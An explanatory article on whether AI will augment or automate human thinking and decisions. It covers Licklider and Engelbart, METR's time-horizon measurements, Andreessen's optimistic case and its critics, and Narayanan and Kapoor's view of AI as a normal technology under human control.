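# AI as a tool for human thinking and decisions: the optimistic accounts and the disputes about them

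## What it means for AI to augment people

Augmentation means using artificial intelligence (AI) to make a person better at a task they still perform or direct, whereas automation means using AI to perform the task in their place. Some writers hold that augmentation will, or at least could, be the main effect of advanced AI, with people analysing more, deciding better and staying in charge. Critics doubt that people will think and decide better, that they will stay in charge, or both. The argument began decades before the systems it now mainly concerns. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, answer questions and produce working software.

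Four groups of writers defend some form of the optimistic view, for different reasons. Technology optimists expect cheap machine intelligence to improve almost every human decision. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly and stay under human control. Some economists and designers think AI may or may not end up augmenting people, and they want companies and governments to steer it towards doing so. A fourth group wants AI forecasts and advice to improve the decisions of governments and other large organizations.

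### A doctor reads a scan

Suppose a doctor has to read a chest scan and write a report on it. If software marks areas that look suspicious, and she studies those areas and the rest of the scan and makes up her own mind, the software is a tool, meaning a system that acts only when someone uses it and whose results a person decides how to apply. If the software proposes a diagnosis that she can accept, change or reject, it provides decision support, which means giving forecasts, options or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. In both cases she still performs the task, and if her reports get better, the software has augmented her. If the software issues the report itself and no doctor looks at the scan, the hospital has automated the task, whether the reports are good or bad.

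An agent is a system that is given a goal and then chooses and carries out many steps towards it without asking. An agent told to clear the morning's scans might fetch each patient's older images, compare them, request another view, write the reports and send them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) makes a similar distinction within research between AI scientific assistants, which support particular activities such as image interpretation under close human direction, and agentic scientific systems, which plan and execute a whole computational workflow.

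An AI tool can automate work, and an AI agent can augment the person doing it. "Tool" and "agent" describe how a system works, while "augmentation" and "automation" describe what people use it for. A doctor who has an agent search twelve years of records and then reads the scan herself is using the agent for augmentation. A crude program that marks every scan below some threshold as normal automates the report, though nobody would call it an agent.

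Calling a product "augmenting" also means little unless the task is named, because the same software can automate a small task and augment a larger one. Software that measures a nodule automates the measuring, but it augments the doctor's reporting if she writes better reports because she no longer measures by hand. Most augmentation probably works this way, with a machine taking over a small part of a task that a person still does.

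A stricter standard is human-AI synergy, in which a person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor alone catches 80 of 100 tumours, the software alone catches 92, and the two together catch 88, with equal numbers of false alarms. The software has augmented the doctor, but a hospital that cared only about catching tumours would do better to use the software alone. If the two together caught 95, the hospital would have a reason to keep the doctor involved.

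### Where the idea comes from

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist Licklider tried to keep track of how he spent the hours he regarded as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs, or taught an assistant to plot them. Once he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, no two of which defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, then took a few seconds to find what he wanted to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

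Licklider's log is thin evidence, since he was its only subject and admitted that the sampling was inadequate. It records how he spent his time but can't show that a person who got those hours back would think better. Still, he drew from it a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw the graphs and do the routine work that fills the time between decisions. People would also handle the rare situations for which the machine had no procedure, because many unlikely events can together be too probable to neglect. Computers would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching too, but with "a clearly secondary status", so reading a scan would remain the doctor's job.

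Licklider wanted a closer partnership than people have with machines that merely extend the arm or eye. He hoped people could work out what the problem was in conversation with the computer, fast enough for decisions that can't wait. He distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, in which engineers set out to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to fill the gaps, so that the people are there "more to help than to be helped". That description would fit a doctor who spends her day confirming machine-written reports because the software can't yet handle a few odd cases.

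Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever. He wrote that machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded that they could dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", so one of the founding texts of augmentation contains no promise that they will stay in charge.

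*Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report that the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote for the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research, set no such time limit on the project. Engelbart defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions, whether faster, better, or in cases where the person could previously make no progress. He wanted to improve the whole system: a person together with artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language (the concepts and symbols in which the person thinks), methodology and training. For the doctor, these would be the screen and software, the categories she uses to sort what she sees, the order in which she looks, and the practice that makes her good at all of it.

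Engelbart treated tools, concepts, methods and training as one system because people think in small steps and can't take in a complex problem whole. Tools, concepts and methods break the problem into manageable pieces, and training makes the pieces usable. He expected an improvement in any one part to lead to improvements in the others. He also thought that lack of intelligence was unlikely to be the limit on a person's effectiveness, which is a substantial bet because it places the room for progress in what surrounds the brain.

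His example was an architect working at a screen about three feet wide, with a computer as "clerk". As the architect designs a building on a steep hillside, the clerk redraws the view when he changes the walls, looks up catalogue data, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. At the end, he saves the design and the reasoning behind it on a tape, where a builder, a client or another architect can explore them and add notes, so the system helps a group as well as one person.

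Engelbart also proposed starting with the quickest gains and using them to pursue the next ones, so he wanted the first prototype to help computer programmers. On his account, a hospital that buys scan-reading software and changes nothing else has changed only one of the four parts, and a disappointing result would not be very surprising. His account is a useful warning for anyone who tests AI on people who have had no time to adapt to it, but it also means believers in augmentation can always blame disappointing results on the training.

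### Three claims inside the optimistic view

Present-day optimists usually run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The performance claim: people with AI perform better.
- The control claim: AI stays under human direction.
- The comparison claim: forgoing or delaying AI is more dangerous than building it.

The hospital example shows that one of these claims can hold while another fails. The doctor's reports may improve so much with the software that she stops disagreeing with it. The performance claim then holds, but her role in directing the work is reduced to signing the reports. If she instead keeps the final word and uses it to overrule correct diagnoses, she remains in control but performance suffers. In a region with no doctors who can read scans, a fully automatic and rather error-prone reading may still be better than none. That would favour building the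 software, even though it wouldn't augment anyone's reading of scans. Someone who wanted to automate everything could accept the comparison claim, so it can't by itself support augmentation.

The three claims also need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test the performance claim by comparing people who use AI with people alone and AI alone. The control claim depends partly on whether AI systems follow instructions and partly on what hospitals, companies and armies choose to hand over to them, which laboratory experiments can't settle. The comparison claim is the hardest to check because it compares two futures, only one of which will happen.

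The technology optimists need all three claims. They rely most on the comparison claim, because their case against slowing down depends on the harm that people would suffer without AI, and they tend to take control largely for granted. The "normal technology" account relies mostly on the control claim. If institutions adopt AI slowly and decide how much to hand over to it, much of the account still holds even if people with AI are only a little better than people without it. The account needs the comparison claim only in a modest form, as an objection to drastic restrictions.

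The economists and designers claim that people with AI can perform much better if somebody builds AI for that purpose. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) treats total automation as one of several directions in which AI could develop, and argues that too much research goes into it. (Narayanan belongs to both camps, whose views are compatible.) The economists and designers treat human direction as a design goal rather than a prediction. They say little about the comparison claim because they are asking which AI to build.

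People who want AI to advise governments and other bodies apply the performance claim to groups. This goes further than applying it to individuals, because better advice to each member doesn't necessarily produce a better joint decision. They rely on the control claim when officials or citizens receive the advice and decide. Some also argue, in a version of the comparison claim, that institutions without such help will cope badly with future problems, including those caused by AI.

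### What AI systems now do unattended

All three claims look different depending on how much AI can do with nobody directing it. The usual yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in a collection, then has an AI system attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified notation, with t for the human time and h for the system's horizon,

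P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". For 80% success the task has to be shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/b). With b = 1, for example, a system with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%. These are hours of human work; the machine may finish much sooner.

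By late 2026, AI systems could complete many well-specified software and research jobs that take a skilled person several hours, though not dependably. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can be expected to complete at a given success rate. On its chart, the horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR had warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable values above 16 hours at 50% success. Its newest measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models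 are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff found useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports gains in daily work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

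The reliability of the horizons is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure, or roughly nine hours. This is partly because benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, and partly because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may work up to ten times faster. The gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as a description of office work, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's own success rates rose substantially in seven months.

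Statistical reanalyses have found weaknesses in time horizons as a measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Extending an AI system's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon.

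Whether an AI agent can do a task alone depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 25% of tasks writing code to serve finished models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that human researchers remain in control of the process even at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in research to AI. These examples still reflect Licklider's division between routine work for machines and judgment for people, but the machines' share now includes jobs that would take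 a person most of a day.

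## The case that more intelligence for everyone improves decisions

Technology optimists expect machines that can do hours of skilled work to supply cheap intelligence to everyone. The best-known statement of their case is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which argues that AI can improve everything people care about because nearly all of it depends on intelligence. Andreessen helped write the first widely used web browser and later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His statement at a US Senate forum on AI innovation appears in the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

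Andreessen's argument may be right, but he has a large financial stake in it because his firm invests in AI companies. He also has some power to act on it, since he advises the US President on science and technology. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a critical profile in Spider's Web, cites a New York Times count of over $115 million in political donations from the firm and its founders in the current election cycle.

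### Andreessen's four premises

Andreessen doesn't number his premises, but his positive case rests on these four:

1. Intelligence improves outcomes in almost every part of life.
2. AI raises the intelligence that each person can call on.
3. Leaders' decisions affect everyone they lead, so better decisions by leaders bring multiplied benefits.
4. Higher productivity creates new demand and, with it, new work.

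He concludes that people will be much better off if AI spreads quickly and widely, and he calls spreading it a moral obligation.

Andreessen draws on social science and history to support the claim that intelligence improves outcomes. He says social science shows that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work, earn more, live longer, and be better at resolving conflicts and raising children. He also credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years.

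The social science compares people with their contemporaries, while the history compares whole societies across time. In his critical notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs accepts the historical claim but points out that most of the rise came in the past hundred years. That is far too fast for human brains to have evolved, so the gains must have come largely from accumulated knowledge, machinery and institutions. This fits Engelbart's view that the room for progress lies mostly in what surrounds the brain. That explanation may even help Andreessen, since AI is also outside the brain, but it means we can't learn much about what AI will do from studies of clever individuals.

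Andreessen describes his premise about AI more vividly than his other premises. He predicts that every child will have a tutor of infinite patience and knowledge, and every adult an assistant who is also coach, adviser and therapist. He expects scientists, artists, engineers and doctors to have the equivalent in their own fields. Jacobs complains that Andreessen gives AI human virtues here but insists elsewhere that it is only code. I doubt this hurts the argument much, because a program can explain fractions repeatedly without feeling patience.

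A more serious difficulty is that access to an intelligent AI may not help people in the same way as being intelligent themselves. Suppose clever people live longer partly because they notice a symptom early, realise that it matters and stick to the treatment. An AI adviser can explain the symptom and the treatment to someone who asks, but that person still has to notice the symptom, realise it is worth asking about and follow the treatment.

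Andreessen thinks that helping leaders "may be the most important of all". By leaders he means chief executives and officials but also coaches and teachers, and he extends the point to military commanders. If a leader's decision improves the lives of n people by an amount d each, the total benefit is n × d. But d can be negative, so the same multiplication applies to harm, whether it comes from a leader's mistakes or malice.

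On work, he argues that when technology lets firms produce more with less, prices fall. Customers spend what they save on other things, and firms hire people to make those things. Wages also rise because employers compete for workers who now produce more. He says that people who expect mass unemployment commit the "lump of labour fallacy" by assuming there is a fixed amount of work to divide between people and machines.

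Andreessen is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but it doesn't follow that people will get the new work. He argues that even if machines replaced all existing human labour, entrepreneurs would meet the explosion of new demand by employing as many people and as much AI as they could. If AI can do the new jobs as well and as cheaply as it did the old ones, they might employ very few people. In that case, his argument establishes that the economy would grow, but not that wages and jobs would.

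### What Andreessen says in 2026

In *Marc Andreessen*, a January interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, Andreessen (2026) still holds all four premises. He now compares AI to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold, because he says AI turns sand, the raw material of computer chips, into thought. But he has changed the argument in three important ways.

He now expects the most able people to gain most. He says AI makes people who are good at something very good at it and makes the best "spectacularly great", and that he has friends who feel ten times as productive at programming as before. Suppose AI doubles a good programmer's output from 10 units to 20 and multiplies a great programmer's output by ten, from 20 units to 200. Both are better off, but the gap between them grows from 10 units to 180. In the 2023 essay he wrote that everyone would have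 the same kind of help. That is compatible with his current view but gives a different impression.

Andreessen also discusses tutoring, where AI might narrow gaps that it opens elsewhere. He cites Bloom's "2 sigma" effect, a well-known claim in education research that one-to-one tutoring raises results by two standard deviations, which would lift an average pupil to about the 98th percentile (he says the 99th). Only rich families could ever afford such tutoring, he says, but AI could offer something like it to everyone. Bloom's claim concerns human tutors, though, and AI tutors may not work as well, because a child may work harder for a person who is watching than for a program she can close.

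Andreessen also points to population decline. He argues that many countries will have fewer workers, so AI and robots will arrive "precisely when we actually need them". Using machines for jobs that nobody is left to do is automation, which could be very welcome in a shrinking country without making anyone think or decide better. His firm nevertheless says he describes AI less as a replacement technology than as a universal layer of "cognitive augmentation", in its summary of a May conversation (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*).

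The two descriptions are harder to combine if machines can already do what people do. Hale (2026), in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, reports Andreessen's claim that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above the human level across most intellectual work, is already here. An adviser that good could often do the job without the person it advises. In the January interview, Andreessen describes founders who want to run whole companies alone with AI, and says AI is also becoming a better manager. AI would greatly augment these founders, but not the staff they would otherwise have hired.

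The third change concerns speed. Andreessen says that US productivity has grown over the past 50 years at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970, and about a third of its pace between 1870 and 1940. He argues that even if AI tripled productivity growth, job turnover would only return to its level in the decades before 1930, which people at the time experienced as full of opportunity. Mass unemployment would require productivity to grow by perhaps 10 to 50% a year, which no economy has ever achieved. If that did happen, prices would collapse, so that a $100 item might fall to $10 and then $1, and governments could cheaply support anyone without a job. This is a sensible fallback, but it is weaker than his 2023 claim that technology will never destroy jobs.

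He doesn't expect anything so dramatic, because he thinks regulators, unions and professional cartels will slow AI down. ChatGPT is "almost certainly a better doctor than your doctor", he says, but it can't get a licence or prescribe drugs. In June he made the point more generally, arguing that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological, according to his firm's summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). This may well be true of hospitals, but it also lets him explain any disappointing result, much as Engelbart's followers can always blame the training.

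### Hoffman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Three books and essays from 2025 share Andreessen's hope, but each changes the argument. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who invests in AI companies and sat on Microsoft's board when he wrote, published *Superagency* (2025) with Greg Beato. They define agency as people's ability to make choices and act on them. "Superagency" is what a society gets when AI gives enough people more agency and the effects compound, so that even people who never use AI benefit. Hoffman often compares this to the car, which lets you travel further and also lets a doctor come to your house. Andreessen mostly adds up the benefits to individual users, while Hoffman gives a reason the total might be larger than that sum. The same reasoning applies to harms, since other people's cars also cause traffic.

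Hoffman also puts more weight on learning from mistakes. He favours "iterative deployment", in which companies release AI to the public early, watch how people use it and correct the problems. This works best for harms that show up quickly and can be undone.

In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg focuses on whose purposes AI serves. He wants everyone to have their own superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in almost all intellectual work, and to direct it towards whatever they value. He says rivals instead want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people living on handouts. He expects glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become people's main computers. His company, Meta, sells smart glasses and makes most of its money from advertising.

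This makes the case depend less on Andreessen's list of good outcomes, since people can decide for themselves what counts as good. But a system that goes everywhere with a person and has learned her preferences is also well placed to influence them. If the company that runs it earns more when she buys something or stays longer, its advice involves a conflict of interest that a human adviser would have to declare.

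Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division and so has AI products to sell, departs furthest from Andreessen. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he calls for very capable systems that work within limits, mostly on particular problems such as medicine and clean energy, and rejects unlimited, highly autonomous ones. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, whereas Andreessen treats human control as inherent to AI.

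The case for augmentation can easily become a case for AI's ability on its own, as Suleyman's medical example shows. He reports that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors managed about 20%. This comparison of AI alone with doctors alone is a good reason to want the system in a hospital, but it doesn't show how well a doctor would do with it.

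### When rivals gain it too

All these writers move from what helps one person to what helps everyone. To see where that move can fail, imagine a lawsuit over $100,000 in which the two sides have equally good cases. Write a and b for the quality of their lawyers' work, and suppose that the first side's chance of winning is

P(win) = a / (a + b)

If two sides with equally good lawyers are fighting over $100,000, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected award of $50,000. If AI triples the quality of one side's work, that side's chance rises to 75% and its expected award to $75,000, while the other side's expected award falls to $25,000. If the other side then gets the same AI, the chances return to 50%, but both sides now pay for the software.

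Intelligent people gain some things, such as promotions or places at good universities, by coming ahead of others, and not everyone can do that. Comparing individuals can therefore overstate what everyone would gain from more intelligence, which is a weakness in the social science behind Andreessen's premise. Similarly, a study comparing litigants with AI to litigants without it would find a large benefit, even if repeated many times, but giving AI to all of them would change nobody's chances.

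The little model leaves out some real benefits. Judges may reach the truth more often when both sides argue well. Someone who could never afford a lawyer gains a great deal against a company that always had several. Legal work may also become much cheaper, and Fortune (2025) reports Andreessen's prediction that the price of business services "will collapse". I expect some of that saving to disappear, because if one side files ten motions for the price of one, the other may have to do the same.

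Medicine is the better case for the optimists. If AI helps a doctor find a patient's tumour earlier, the diagnosis itself takes nothing from anyone else, though patients may still compete for a limited number of surgeons. If it helps her cure an infection, the patient's neighbours are safer too. A scientific discovery is an even stronger case, since any number of people can use it at once.

Most work lies somewhere between the lawsuit and the clinic. Lenny's Newsletter's *Marc Andreessen* lists "Don't be fungible" as the career advice he keeps returning to. In the interview, Andreessen urges programmers, designers and product managers to use AI to learn each other's jobs, because people who can do two or three of them become very valuable. This is probably good advice for any one listener. If they all take it, the skills stop being rare and the extra pay shrinks, but customers may still get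 better products. Andreessen made a similar argument in 2023 in reply to fears of inequality. He said that companies get rich by selling to as many people as possible, competition drives prices down, and customers keep most of the value. I find this fairly persuasive for products, but it doesn't help in a contest where what people want is to win.

### Better means to bad ends

Even if everyone's abilities improve, people may use them badly. Jacobs objects that Andreessen's list of what intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons. A clever fraudster does more harm than a stupid one, and a dictator with excellent advisers may stay in power longer.

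Andreessen agrees with one of the five dangers people usually raise, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. But he argues that governments can't keep AI from bad people, since it consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn, and that trying to stop its spread would require totalitarian surveillance. He also says that every harmful use he has heard of is already illegal, and that legislators can ban any new one. Finally, he argues that the abilities that make AI useful for doing harm also make it useful to the people whose job is to prevent harm, so governments and companies should use it for cyberdefence, biological defence and proving that videos are real.

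The reply about defence is the strongest of these, but it shows only that defenders gain something, not that they gain as much as attackers. An attacker may need only one weak point, while a defender has to fix them all, and hospitals and town councils tend to do so slowly. In other fields, defenders may have the advantage. A bank with millions of transactions to learn from, for example, can probably use AI to spot fraud better than most fraudsters can use it to hide. The two sides' gains would therefore have to be compared separately for each threat.

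The reply about law works for people whom the police can catch, but it works badly for governments, which make their own laws. The premise about leaders predicts its largest effects in governments. Jacobs applies this objection to war, where Andreessen expects better-informed leaders to avoid needless bloodshed. Jacobs answers that leaders who want to kill large numbers of people aren't doing so for lack of information. The optimist can still say that more leaders cause harm by mistake than on purpose. That may be true, but it is a claim about leaders' motives, and no fact about AI can establish it.

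### Whether faster work becomes more output

Andreessen's premise about productivity starts from firms producing more with less, so it depends on the time workers save being turned into goods and services that people use. Programming is a useful example because Andreessen thinks it is where individuals have gained most so far.

The gain in one task can be far larger than the gain in the finished product. In the January interview, Andreessen himself calls a job a bundle of tasks. AI may greatly speed up one of them while the rest take as long as before.

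A simple calculation shows how most of the gain can vanish between the code and the release. Suppose a release takes a fixed sequence of steps, that writing code makes up a share s of the work, and that AI makes the writing k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose that writing code is a third of the work and that AI makes it ten times faster, which is the sort of gain Andreessen's friends report. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of about 1.43, so the same team could release 43% more software with nobody wasting any time. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 50%. (Real projects don't proceed in such tidy steps, so this is only an illustration.)

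One remaining step is for a person to check the machine's code. If that review is what delays releases, a better code-writing system won't help much until people can trust its work with less checking.

More releases don't necessarily lead to more use, either. People have limited time to try new software, so additional programs may compete for the same users, as in the lawsuit example. If releases rose while downloads stayed flat, that would be a warning sign, but an imperfect one, because download counts exclude software that companies write for their own use and don't measure whether existing programs have improved.

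Regulation couldn't explain much of such a shortfall. Andreessen blames licences and cartels for slow progress in medicine, but programmers need no licence, and most can publish what they like.

Andreessen predicts that competition will force companies to pass most of the gains from AI on to customers. Earnings could then stay flat while everyone got cheaper and better products, so company profits would be a poor test of whether people are benefiting.

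Andreessen judges technology's effect by productivity growth across the whole economy. According to his firm's summary of his June conversation with Girishankar, he thinks AI has begun to reshape the economy but its largest effects are still ahead. So even by his account, the premise about productivity is still mostly a forecast.

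## The case that AI is a normal technology under human control

Like Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but they think it will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, rather than something like a new species with a future of its own. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

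Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to cover three claims. They describe present AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and recommend treating it as one, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept the recommendation and reject the prediction, since a person who expects AI to escape human control has more reason to want people to keep control of it. Combining the two makes the view harder to test, because if companies did hand control to AI, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the companies had ignored their advice. They call the future they describe the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, and they leave out military AI.

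### Why they expect change to be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, while diffusion is the spread of the technology through firms, professions and public bodies. Narayanan gives an example from programming in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves.

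Progress in AI methods slows when computing power is scarce or when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did in the decades when most of them neglected neural networks. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use.

Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied data for better software. That loop took over two decades because companies can't let cars crash millions of times to learn from the mistakes. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry.

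"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its model for how AI will spread. Electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners at first replaced the tool but kept their old methods, in Engelbart's terms, and they gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

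Hospitals also have reason to adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic sold them a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what a doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who might reoffend or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

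The comparison with electricity has an obvious weakness, because a factory owner had to buy motors, whereas anyone with a phone can try a new AI model the day it comes out. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deploy new abilities to hundreds of millions of people at once, but they say that deployment isn't diffusion, because those people still have to change how they work. They also admit they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving faster than the internet did. People once had years to get used to a technology while prices fell, and now they have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it.

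### What test scores leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks measure progress in invention but that people mistake them for measures of usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. Much of a lawyer's value comes from work such as drafting a filing, where good lawyers disagree about strategy and there is no answer key.

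Most benchmarks share this problem because they favour tasks that a computer can mark, as Naam also complained. The easier a task is to mark, the less it tends to resemble professionals' daily work. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have developers build the product, give it to professionals in realistic conditions and measure how much it helps. They report that such studies generally find modest benefits, and that AI augments professionals more than it replaces them.

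This argument is a good reason not to infer from an exam result that AI can replace lawyers. It is a weaker reason to ignore rising scores, since a model that knows more law is probably a more useful assistant. It also means that no benchmark result can count for much against the normal-technology view, so better evidence would have to come from what people do with AI.

### How much people use AI

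The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it.

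Their guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. It adds that about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

People who think diffusion is fast usually point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people will try anything that gets enough publicity, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. Their reply works only if both figures count users over the same length of time, because any service has more users in a month than in a week.

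ChatGPT's weekly user count and the US Census Bureau's survey of firms can give opposite impressions of how widely AI is used, because they measure different things. The weekly count includes a student who asks one homework question and leaves out everyone who uses only a rival product. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, so a firm where one clerk uses it to tidy up emails counts the same as a firm that has reorganised itself around AI. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. A firm that used AI only for marketing could truthfully answer no before the change and yes after it, so combining the results from before and after will show a jump caused by the new wording rather than by growth in AI use.

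The slow-diffusion claim is about how many hours people spend using AI and how much depends on the result, and neither measure records these. ChatGPT's user numbers could double while firms changed very little. But Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on hours and doctors can't show that diffusion is still slow, because they come from 2024, before agents could do several hours of skilled work.

The wider economy offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he agreed with them about jobs because growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Slow diffusion would look like this, but the early part of a fast change might look much the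 same.

### Capability and power

Slow diffusion gives people time to keep control, but it doesn't guarantee that they can. To argue that they can, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change its surroundings. Software that reads scans better than any doctor is highly capable, but it has hardly any power if it can only put a mark on a screen. It has much more if the hospital lets it order treatment.

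Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably grow indefinitely. The fear is that more capable systems will gain more power, and that this will lead to loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against people's wishes in ways nobody can stop or reverse. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on alignment, or making the system's goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power from it.

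Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual picture of superintelligence, in which AI passes humans on a scale of intelligence that runs from insects upwards. Modern people can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains, because they have better tools and knowledge. If AI is one more tool, it should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

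"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that chess is an exception. A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it suggests, because the game rewards fast calculation. The paper argues that few real tasks are like this. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people control the rest.

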